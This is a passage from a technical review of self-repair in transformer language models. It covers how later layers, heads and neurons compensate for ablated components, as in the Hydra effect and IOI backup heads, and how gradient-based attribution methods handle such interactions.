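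To estimate how much the model compensated, they plotted the compensatory effect against the direct effect for every prompt and fitted a straight line for each layer. The slope gives the fraction of the lost contribution that later layers restored. It was below 1 at every layer past the thirteenth, so the repair was incomplete, and it was about 0.7 in the middle layers. The fit was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how large. It would be 100% if later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss.

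The source of the compensation also changed with depth. Attention layers accounted for a larger share of the response to early ablations. By layer 23, where compensation was most regular, almost all of it came from MLPs that erased less. Hardly any of the compensation there fit the name "Hydra effect", which suggests one attention layer taking over the work of another. McGrath and colleagues concede that the name is not quite accurate, because the Hydra grew more heads than it lost, whereas the model still ends up worse off on average.

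Later layers did not compensate when early layers were ablated. The early layers had almost no direct effect on the answer, but ablating them lowered the logit a great deal because later layers depended on them. The effect of the last layers was mostly direct, since few layers come after them.

The experiment also showed that self-repair can develop without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2's backup heads might result from dropout, and it may still have contributed in that model.

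### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of what a language model processes. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single attention heads on general text. In their main experiment, they ran Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the actual next token. They repeated the measurement on GPT-2, other Pythia models and models from other families.

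Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so when Rushing and Nanda compared models, they averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. This keeps tokens where the head does nothing from diluting the average, but the averages then describe each head only where its direct effect is highest.

In all the model families, later components partly compensated for the ablation of many heads in the later layers. Ablating one of these heads usually still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount. Compensation occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so no attention or MLP layer comes after those heads, and only the final normalisation step could have compensated for them.

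Compensation can vary greatly from one token to the next, even when a head shows repair on average. Rushing and Nanda found this for heads 20.6 and 22.11, two of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M for which they plotted 5,000 individual tokens each. Another of the four, head 20.14, had large direct effects that barely predicted the effect of ablating it, possibly because the model repaired it almost completely. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Some of this variation may come from the replacement vectors, since McGrath and colleagues found substantial differences between replacements drawn from different prompts.

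Data like these make repair hard to state as a percentage. If a head contributes 0.01 to the right logit and ablating it raises that logit by 0.09, the self-repair is 0.10, or 1,000% of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found that such ratios were often too extreme to interpret. They also reject the idea that models repair 70% of the direct effect of every late head. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues reported is the slope of a line fitted to whole middle layers on factual prompts, so it can't be used as a correction factor for a single head.

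Not every kind of head seems to have a replacement. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that models don't seem to compensate for the ablation of previous token heads or induction heads. These heads supply information to later heads, so a measure based on direct effects would be a poor test of them.

A search can still find circuits when other components partly compensate for an ablation. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so one of these can lose a large fraction of its measured effect and still stand out. McGrath and colleagues similarly note that ablation scores retain some information as long as compensation stays below 100%. Neither argument holds when compensation exceeds 100%, as it does in the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that name mover 9.6 had the second-highest denoising score (1.085) of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.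 But ablating it in the intact model raised the logit difference by 0.473, so it ranked 142nd by noising score and would be missed by a search that kept only the heads with the highest noising scores.

### The hand-off in the IOI circuit

In the IOI circuit, compensation occurs between groups of heads that researchers had already identified. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%, compared with the 5% Wang and colleagues found using mean ablation. The eight documented backups were already active in the intact model, but their combined direct contribution roughly tripled after the removal, from 0.57 to 1.68. They also responded more strongly as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, while randomly chosen heads did not.

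A larger direct contribution doesn't prove that the behaviour depends on the increase. To test whether it does, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups could still contribute but could not respond to the removal. Freezing them lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57 ± 0.09. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27 ± 0.37, which is compatible with no effect.

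The 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, possibly because other components react when the backups can't. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads ranked highest by their own method, conditional co-ablation, the loss was 0.90, which suggests that some of the repair also passes through heads that Wang and colleagues did not label as backups.

Removing all eleven heads together, both name movers and backups, did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, which confirms that the group matters.

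### Which heads are the backups?

Results for a group don't show which of its members compensate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated each of the eight heads separately and measured how much the logit difference fell, first with the three name movers active and then with all three ablated. The table gives their results, with the second value calculated from the first and the change. Negative values mean ablating the head improved performance.

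| Head | Behaviour described by Wang and colleagues | Name movers active | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
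| 11.9 | Attends equally to both names and copies both | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and raises its logit | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

Ablating the name movers changed the effects of three of the four heads that resemble them by less than 0.02 each, although all four seem like natural replacements. The largest changes were in head 10.2, whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2, which hurt performance in the intact model but helped after the ablation. Together these two heads account for about four-fifths of the total change of 1.06.

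The largest change came from a head outside the list, negative name mover 10.7. It lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 when the name movers are ablated. This change of 1.52 is larger than the eight backups' changes combined, and Wang and colleagues had observed the same reversal in their own experiment. So a large part of GPT-2 small's compensation for losing its name movers comes from another head no longer lowering the logit difference. The MLPs in the Chinchilla model similarly compensated mostly by erasing less.

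These results don't contradict the hand-off that Gong and colleagues measured, because the rise from 0.57 to 1.68 is a total for eight heads and could come mostly from a few of them. The results do call into question whether each of the eight should be labeled a "backup".

Part of the disagreement comes from how Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, a head qualified if its direct effect exceeded the 2% threshold after the name movers were ablated, even if it had contributed just as much before. In the table, heads 10.10 and 10.1 each contribute about 0.1 whether or not the name movers are active, so they may be weaker name movers rather than backups. Similarly, Rushing and Nanda found that on general text the supposed backups sometimes copy names while the rest of the model is intact.

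Another difference is that the hand-off figures are direct contributions, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the total effect of ablating a head. Suppose head 10.10 writes "Mary" more strongly once the name movers are ablated, and negative name mover 11.10, one layer later, suppresses "Mary" more strongly in response. The direct contribution of 10.10 would rise, but the total effect of ablating it might not. Recording both quantities for each head in the same runs would show whether this happens.

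The replacement values also differ. Gong and colleagues describe ablation as setting a component's output to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names. With zero ablation, the name movers add nothing to the stream that later heads read. With resample ablation, the stream may still contain a signal that some head has copied a name, so a backup that responds when that signal is absent could stay inactive. This can't be the whole explanation, because mean ablation over three-name prompts should preserve the same signal, and Wang and colleagues found the backups using that method.

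Zeroing several heads can also reduce the norm of the residual stream, so the normalisation step scales up everything that remains. Gong and colleagues checked for this by holding the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model. The documented backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling accounts for only a small part of it.

In at least one other case, the choice between mean and resample ablation made little difference. When GPT-2 small completes a later year, its third MLP (MLP 2) partly compensates for both MLP 1 and MLP 3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions of 0.216 and 0.134 with mean ablation, and 0.194 and 0.087 with resample ablation. They don't report this comparison for the eight IOI heads, so the effect of the replacement value there remains uncertain.

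### Other models and other tasks

The evidence from newer models is mixed. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, covering six architecture families, and looked for induction heads that became more important after they removed an initial set. In all eight models, adding these heads made the circuit more complete than adding the same number of random heads. In five, it also made the circuit more complete than adding the next-ranked induction heads. This suggests that many models have backup heads for induction, contrary to the informal impression of Rushing and Nanda. The tests didn't measure how much of the lost performance these heads restore.

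Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup and found none. They studied how models predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with one like "storm". They measured the output as the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for things. In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, they ranked the connections between components by estimated importance and took the smallest set that reproduced at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts.

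Ablating just the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 6% of the difference in each of the four models. Ablating 20 of the next 180 connections did less damage, and even the most damaging set left 58%. Far more of the behaviour would have survived if later components had compensated for the top 20 as the Chinchilla model's middle layers did for one another.

Punzo and colleagues then excluded the whole circuit and ran the search again on the remaining connections. The best circuit they found reproduced less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they excluded only the top 20 connections, the best circuit reproduced between 1.6% and 5.6%. They conclude that the models have no strong, compact backup under this test, but they don't rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that a different dataset or objective would reveal.

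The search might also have missed a backup for other reasons. It scores each connection separately, so it can undervalue connections that matter only in combination. It also removed the early steps of the computation along with the late ones. The connection from the input to MLP 0 is among the most important in the circuit, and MLP 0 mainly prepares information about the verb for later components. A backup for those components would probably need the same information, so cutting this connection would disable both them and the backup. Wang and colleagues could see the IOI backups because they removed only the name movers, at the end of the circuit, and left in place the S-inhibition heads, which steered the backups towards "Mary".

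The replacement values made compensation harder too. Punzo and colleagues replaced activations from "inspected" with activations from "flooded", which favour the opposite answer. A backup would have had to outweigh evidence for "storm" as well as supply the missing evidence for "engineer". In the IOI experiments, the replacement prompts contained neither "Mary" nor "John" and so favoured neither name. A closer equivalent of those experiments for animacy would ablate only the late MLPs that write the preference, leave MLP 0 intact, and use replacement prompts that favour neither people nor things.

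## What makes a network compensate?

When a researcher ablates a head in a transformer, the later components run the same computation as before on a changed residual stream, so any compensation has to come from how their outputs depend on that stream. Researchers have traced compensation to the normalisation step, to neurons and heads that were counteracting the ablated component, and to heads that can perform the same function.

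### Rescaling by the normalisation step

The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a factor $\sigma$ proportional to the stream's length, so an ablation that shortens the stream scales up every other component's contribution.

How much normalisation compensates for an ablation depends on the direction of the vector removed. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the head supplies a vector of length 1. If that vector points the same way as the rest of the stream, zeroing it leaves a length of 9, and normalisation scales the remainder up by 10/9. This restores the original vector, so the ablation changes no logits. If the head's vector is at right angles to the rest, the remaining length is 9.95 and normalisation scales it up by a factor of only 1.005. If it points against the rest, removing it lengthens the stream, and normalisation scales everything else down. Rushing and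 Nanda expect that removing a head usually shortens the stream, because when a head strongly predicts the right token, other components tend to predict it too.

For a head with only the normalisation step after it, they derive the change in the right token's logit, with $\sigma'$ for the factor after the ablation:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

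Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 1 of it, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 1.02 = −0.82 instead of −1. The 2% change in scale offsets 18% of the drop because it applies to the whole logit, not just the head's part. The same 2% would add only 0.07 to the IOI logit difference of 3.56, so rescaling matters less when the measured quantity is small.

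To test whether normalisation helps a network compensate for an ablated head, Rushing and Nanda ablated heads while freezing every later component except the normalisation factor. The logit fell noticeably less than when they froze the factor too. They also measured the factor for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head had its highest direct effect. The factor fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. No attention or MLP layer follows these heads, so only the rescaling could have raised the logit.

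The paper estimates that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models, but treats this figure as a rough indication. To avoid extreme ratios, the estimate uses only the 2% of tokens with the highest direct effects and limits each token's ratio to between 0 and 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean that rescaling repairs about a third of the loss on most tokens, or that it more than makes up for the loss on 30% of tokens and does nothing on the others. The paper also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If all the mechanisms together restored half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be 60% of the repair.

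Rescaling is the least interesting form of compensation, because no other component takes over the role of the ablated one. Researchers can remove it by fixing the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model, and can reduce it by avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the residual stream's length most.

### Neurons that stop opposing a head

McGrath and colleagues found that when an earlier component is ablated, later MLP layers often compensate by erasing less. Rushing and Nanda, who call this anti-erasure, looked for the neurons responsible. Anti-erasure requires the later component to depend on the earlier one. If a third component drove both, the later one would erase just as much after the earlier one was ablated.

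They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, just before the final MLP, and picked the 2% of tokens on which that MLP compensated most. For each token, they found the neuron that compensated most. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole often raised that logit strongly on the same tokens, so a researcher who looked only at the layer's total would have missed this erasure.

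A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, whose final MLP has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Which neurons compensate varies from token to token. After head 10.11 was ablated, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons suppress different sets of related tokens.

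About 40% of the neurons in these layers changed their contributions by small amounts that mostly cancelled out. Adding up the changes from only the neurons that compensated most can therefore overstate the layer's total repair.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also oppose earlier components. The best-known case, described by McDougall and colleagues in 2023, is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the model's two negative name movers. This head suppresses the token the model is already predicting. When the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, head 10.7 attends to "Mary" in the prompt and lowers its logit. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction, so head 10.7 suppresses it less. Rushing and Nanda regard this as the same pattern as anti-erasure, but in an attention head.

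Copy suppression explains why head 10.7, which nobody had labelled a backup, changed the most after the name movers were removed. It doesn't fully explain the size of that change, because a head with nothing left to suppress should have no effect, yet head 10.7 ended up raising the logit difference. One possibility is that without the name movers, the stream it reads leans slightly towards "John" on some prompts, and the head then suppresses "John".

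### Heads that take over a job

A true backup head does something new after an ablation, or does much more of what it was already doing. This requires some signal that the task is still undone. Rushing and Nanda propose that earlier components write a signal that a name needs to be copied, and that the first capable head copies the name and marks the task as complete. If an ablation removes that head, the signal is still in the residual stream when a later head reads it.

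They have two pieces of evidence. First, they fed the backup name movers the stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to copy names. This shows that the backups can respond to the same input as the name movers. It doesn't show what normally stops them from copying names, because the procedure is equivalent to zeroing every head and MLP in between. Second, they added a head's own output back into the stream it reads. The more output they added, the less head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributed to the right token, as would happen if its output marked the job as done. However, other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two effects.

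Measuring a head's contribution only before and after an ablation can't reveal how it got from one value to the other.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the degree of ablation instead. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) to judge whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and for each model they kept the pairs it judged correctly, which numbered between 478 and 598. They measured the average logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the average logit of the tokens for the wrong one.

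The analysis used units smaller than heads, such as single neurons or single output channels of a head. Each unit adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the prompt. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Setting these core neurons to their values on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the total effect.

The dose $\lambda$ says where an intervention puts a core neuron between its two natural values. If the neuron takes the value $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on its partner, then setting it to $v$ gives the dose

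$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2} .$$

Suppose a neuron is at 6 on a true statement and at 2 on its false partner. The doses are then:

| Value given to the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 replaces it with the opposite. Zero ablation here pushes the neuron well past its value for "false" on the true statement, and makes the signal for "false" stronger than in the intact model on the false statement. Mean ablation would come close to a dose of 0 if the average were near 4. But for a pair with values of 4.1 and 3.9, an average of 5 would give a dose of 10 or −10.

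Researchers who use ordinary ablations therefore apply a different dose on every prompt without knowing it. This may explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda observed. Researchers can't check this directly on ordinary text, because a prompt there has no partner of the opposite class to define the dose.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured what each later unit contributed at each dose. With the core neurons held at dose $\lambda$, they switched a unit $r$ to the value it takes on the partner statement and recorded how far the verdict's margin fell. This drop is the contribution $E_r$, which is negative if the unit was working against the verdict. They report that it follows a straight line:

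$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core neurons carry no information about truth, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to them. Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative and a relay if it is positive. One neuron in the last layer of Mistral has $\gamma_r = -0.40$ and $\text{own}_r$ close to −0.39. According to the fitted line, it lowers the margin by about 0.8 in the intact model and by about 0.4 at a dose of 0, and it has almost no effect at −1. If the core neurons were ablated, this neuron would appear to have been recruited, although it would only be lowering the margin less than before.

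### How well does the line fit?

Of the 81 units that come after a core neuron, Ahmad and colleagues count 68 as following the law, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. To qualify, a unit only had to have a slope reliably different from zero, however poorly the line fitted. Of the 13 that failed, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Some of the 68 fit poorly, and in a few of them a single line for both classes of statement explains about a tenth of the variance or less.

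In a better test, the researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked its predictions against contributions measured at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model, when true and false statements each had their own $\text{own}_r$. With one shared value, the prediction for Mistral was worse than guessing the average. The new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve would have done reasonably well. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error, though the curvature was small and hardly changed the slopes.

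If a backup switched on only after a serious loss, its response would stay flat at first and then rise. The averages don't show this pattern, but each one covers hundreds of statement pairs. If the backup switched on at a different dose for each pair, the average could still look close to a line.

The slopes are also partly related to the weights. For each unit, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the vector written by a core neuron aligns with the weights through which the unit reads the stream. Better-aligned units tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative. It also correlates about as well with the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model as with the slope's steepness, so it may reflect the unit's general importance to the verdict.

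The researchers ran the same experiment on the IOI circuit, where other people had chosen the task, the model and most of the heads. They moved name movers 9.6 and 9.9 towards the values these heads take when the two names swap places. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. For the seven heads that appear in both studies, the table compares the slopes with the changes that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured after ablating all three name movers.

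| Head | Slope in the dose experiment | Change in the head's ablation effect without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −0.886 | +1.52 |
| 11.2 | −0.127 | +0.596 |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | +0.066 |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | −0.012 (not significant) | +0.097 |
| 10.1 | −0.004 (not significant) | +0.017 |

The two experiments used different interventions but identified the same three heads in the same order. In both, heads 10.10 and 10.1 hardly responded to the name movers. Head 10.0, which Wang and colleagues classed as a name mover, acted as a counterweight to the other two.

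The third exception, besides heads 10.6 and 10.1, was negative name mover 11.10, whose response curved. It appears to respond to the name movers largely through head 10.7, because its response became nearly straight once the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the name movers. The set of seven heads that qualified depends somewhat on choices in the analysis. With a different reference value for the heads, all ten qualified. When the researchers left out the measurement at a dose of +1, two of the later heads no longer qualified, and one head qualified even though it comes before the name movers and so can't respond to them.

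### One mechanism or several?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single clear explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue for one. In their account, the compensating units already oppose the core neurons in the intact model, and an ablation only releases that opposition.

The units responded even to small disturbances, and their response grew gradually. Most of those that responded strongly were already counteracting the verdict before anyone intervened. This is good evidence against a reserve mechanism that activates only in an emergency.

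The 52 counterweights share only a negative slope, which a unit can have without opposing the verdict. One direction in a Mistral attention head supports the verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and by about 0.30 at a dose of 0. It is a counterweight in that the core's signal reduces its contribution, but it could just as accurately be called a partial backup that contributes more when the core contributes less. Head 10.2 in GPT-2 small behaves similarly. Anti-erasure, copy suppression and a head that reads a "job done" signal would all produce negative slopes, so the law describes how compensation grows with the disturbance but does not identify the computation that produces it. Ahmad and colleagues also leave open whether a unit's contribution changes because its own output changes or because later components use that output differently.

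The evidence is also narrow. Apart from the IOI test, it comes from one true/false task. The researchers chose the units that most strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about networks in general. The line holds only for doses between +1 and −1. Outside that range the response levels off, and just ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines. Ordinary ablations often fall outside it. Mean ablation of head 9.6 does so on 40% of the IOI prompt pairs, so the law doesn't cover many of the experiments it is meant to explain.

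Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures measure different things. The 4.5% is the largest share in a check of three neurons, and it refers to the change in one neuron's own contribution. The 30% compares a head's direct effect with the rescaling of the entire logit, to which every component contributes. Rescaling could therefore restore much of the logit while changing each neuron's contribution only slightly. Ahmad and colleagues also argue that rescaling multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't explain why the neurons they examined switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it.

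The interventions also differ. Swapping a neuron's value for its partner's doesn't remove a vector from the stream, so the stream doesn't necessarily get shorter. In this experiment, a full swap changed the scaling by between −1% and +8%. Ahmad and colleagues say their bound doesn't apply to ablations that delete a component. For those, they recommend freezing the normalisation factors, as Gong and colleagues did in the IOI circuit.

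### Why would training produce this?

Training never rewards a network for continuing to work after a researcher ablates part of it, so compensation must be a by-product of something that training does reward. Dropout rewards a network for not depending on any single part, but it can't be necessary for compensation, because the Chinchilla model compensated despite being trained without it. Instruction tuning isn't necessary either, since Ahmad and colleagues found that the strongest counterweights in each of their four models responded the same way in the version that had only been pretrained.

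Another possibility is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a network's weights during training by penalising the sum of their squares. The penalty is smaller when a job is spread over many parts than when it is concentrated in one. If a correct answer needs a total strength of 1, one part at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 1² = 1, while ten parts at strength 0.1 incur a total penalty of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

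Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, develops this argument for small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 53. Such a network can represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation, and there are 26 equally valid versions of the rotation. With $\alpha_k$ for the strength of version $k$ and $\psi_k$ for how much it helps to separate the right answer from the wrong ones, training with weight decay ends up solving

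$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \alpha_k \psi_k \ge \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the margin needed for a correct answer. The solution makes each $\alpha_k$ proportional to $\psi_k$, so every version is in use. The trained networks behaved accordingly. After they had learned the task, continued training with weight decay increased the number of rotations towards 26. The part of the network's internal state that carried the task grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed the same, but an experimenter had to remove many more to make the network fail. In networks that continued training without weight decay, the number of rotations stayed small.

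This clearly shows that training can create redundancy, but redundancy of this kind isn't self-repair. If ten parts each supply a tenth of the margin, removing one reduces the margin by a tenth and leaves the other nine unchanged. Accuracy may not fall, since the remaining margin can be enough, but no part has compensated for another. Schiffman did not test whether the remaining rotations respond to an ablation. The derivation also assumes that the network has almost finished learning, so that weight decay dominates the training, and language models don't reach that point on ordinary text.

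Some evidence from language models is consistent with computation being spread over many routes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched repeatedly for the circuit that copies a repeated sequence. In Pythia-70M, three searches on the same kind of input agreed on 68% to 73% of the connections. In Pythia-1.4B they agreed on only 21% to 27%, although the circuits performed equally well. The researchers attribute this partly to redundant pathways, which mean the search can keep one route or another. They add that only ablating several of these circuits in the same model would show that it contains spare routes, because an unstable search could also produce low agreement.

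What Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis comes closest to predicting an actual response. On this view, the stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer moves it closer to the right answer. Suppose a component adds half of whatever is missing from a target of 10. If the stream is at 8, the component adds 1. If an ablation has lowered the stream to 4, it adds 3, and the extra 2 makes up half of the four points lost. If earlier components have overshot to 12, it subtracts 1. Plotted against the stream's value, the component's contribution is a straight line with a negative slope, much like the counterweights in the dose experiment, and it needs no separate mechanism for damage.

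Training would favour such corrections because the earlier layers' errors vary from prompt to prompt. The hypothesis also fits the finding that heads in different layers can do the same job, such as copying names. It fits less well with the S-inhibition heads, which are one step in a sequence that later layers don't repeat. Previous token heads and induction heads seemed to go unrepaired. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may need these heads on every prompt. If so, training would not have favoured making another head's work depend on whether they had already done theirs.

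## Do gradient-based scores detect interacting components?

Every ablation described so far required a separate run of the model, which becomes impractical when there are many components to test. Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt if each neuron at each position counts as a separate component (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effects of all these components at once.

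It relies on gradients. The gradient of the output measure $Y$ with respect to an activation is the rate at which $Y$ changes when that activation moves slightly and later components recompute. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, works back from the output and gives this rate for every activation in the model. The experimenter therefore needs one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass through the clean run. With $h_i$ and $h_i'$ for a component's clean and corrupted activations, the estimated drop from noising it is

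$$\hat\Delta_i = (h_i - h_i') \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial h_i} .$$

If an activation falls from 3 to 1 and the slope is 0.5, the estimated drop in $Y$ is 1 point. The estimate would be exact if $Y$ changed at the same rate all the way from 3 to 1. This is a first-order score, meaning it uses the slope and ignores curvature. All the slopes also come from the intact model, where every other component still has its clean value.

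### A redundant pair on a flat curve

Suppose two components each add 6 to a quantity $x$, and the behaviour $Y$ is an S-shaped function of $x$, $Y = 10/(1 + e^{-(x-3)})$. With both active, $x$ is 12, where the curve is almost flat.

| Components removed | Drop estimated from gradients | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| Either one | 0.007 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.015 | 9.52 |

The gradient underestimates the effect of removing one component by a factor of more than 60, because the curve only becomes steep further down. A more accurate estimate of single ablations would fix this error, but even the correct single effects add up to just 0.95, a tenth of the joint effect.

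### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues tried to fix the first kind of error. They compared attribution patching with real patching in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two common reasons why attribution patching missed important components.

Gradient-based scores can underestimate a component's effect when attention is saturated. An attention head scores each position it can attend to by how well that position's key matches the current position's query, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. If one of two positions leads by 8 points, it receives 99.97% of the weight. Corrupting the query might erase that lead and reduce the weight to 50%, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.27 percentage points.

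The fix is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For queries, this means computing the attention weights from the corrupted queries and the clean keys. Keys are harder because each one affects the attention weights at every later position. But changing one key's score leaves the other weights in the same proportions, so a shortcut can handle all the keys together. The whole correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

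The other problem arises when a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later components nearly cancel. Suppose removing a neuron directly lowers performance by 1.0 points, but later layers restore 0.9, so the true drop is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the recovery by 10%, it gives 0.99, and the estimated drop is only 0.01. Self-repair produces this near-cancellation, so the estimate is least reliable for components whose removal the model compensates for well.

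GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. With $L$ for the number of layers and $\hat\Delta_i^{(\ell)}$ for the estimate when layer $\ell$ is blocked, the new score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat\Delta_i^{(\ell)}\right| ,$$

averaged over prompt pairs. In a 12-layer model where one layer does all the repair, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0 for the neuron. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (1.0 + 0.1)/11 = 0.1, ten times the original estimate. That it equals the true drop is a coincidence, since GradDrop is meant to keep such components from vanishing from the ranking and not to measure their effects. It takes about one extra backward pass per layer.

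Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*. When they tested attention components on a prompt about cities and countries, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop raised the ranks of a few neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation usually depends on the prompt.

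Their benchmark was the effect of patching one component in an otherwise intact model. As they acknowledge, this gives low scores to components that later ones compensate for. GradDrop may raise the scores of some of these components, but measured against this benchmark, the higher scores would be errors.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Another approach measures the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply it to the connections between components, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. The existing method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Their version, EAP-IG, borrows integrated gradients, a technique for scoring a model's inputs. It mixes the token vectors of the two prompts in varying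 proportions, runs the model on each mixture and averages the gradients:

$$(h_u - h_u') \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_v}\right|_{e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')} .$$

Here $u$ is the sender, $x_v$ is the receiver's input, and $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$.

This also allows output measures that plain EAP can't use, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the intact model's. It is at its minimum of zero in the intact model, so its gradient there is zero for every component, but the gradient is not zero on the mixed prompts.

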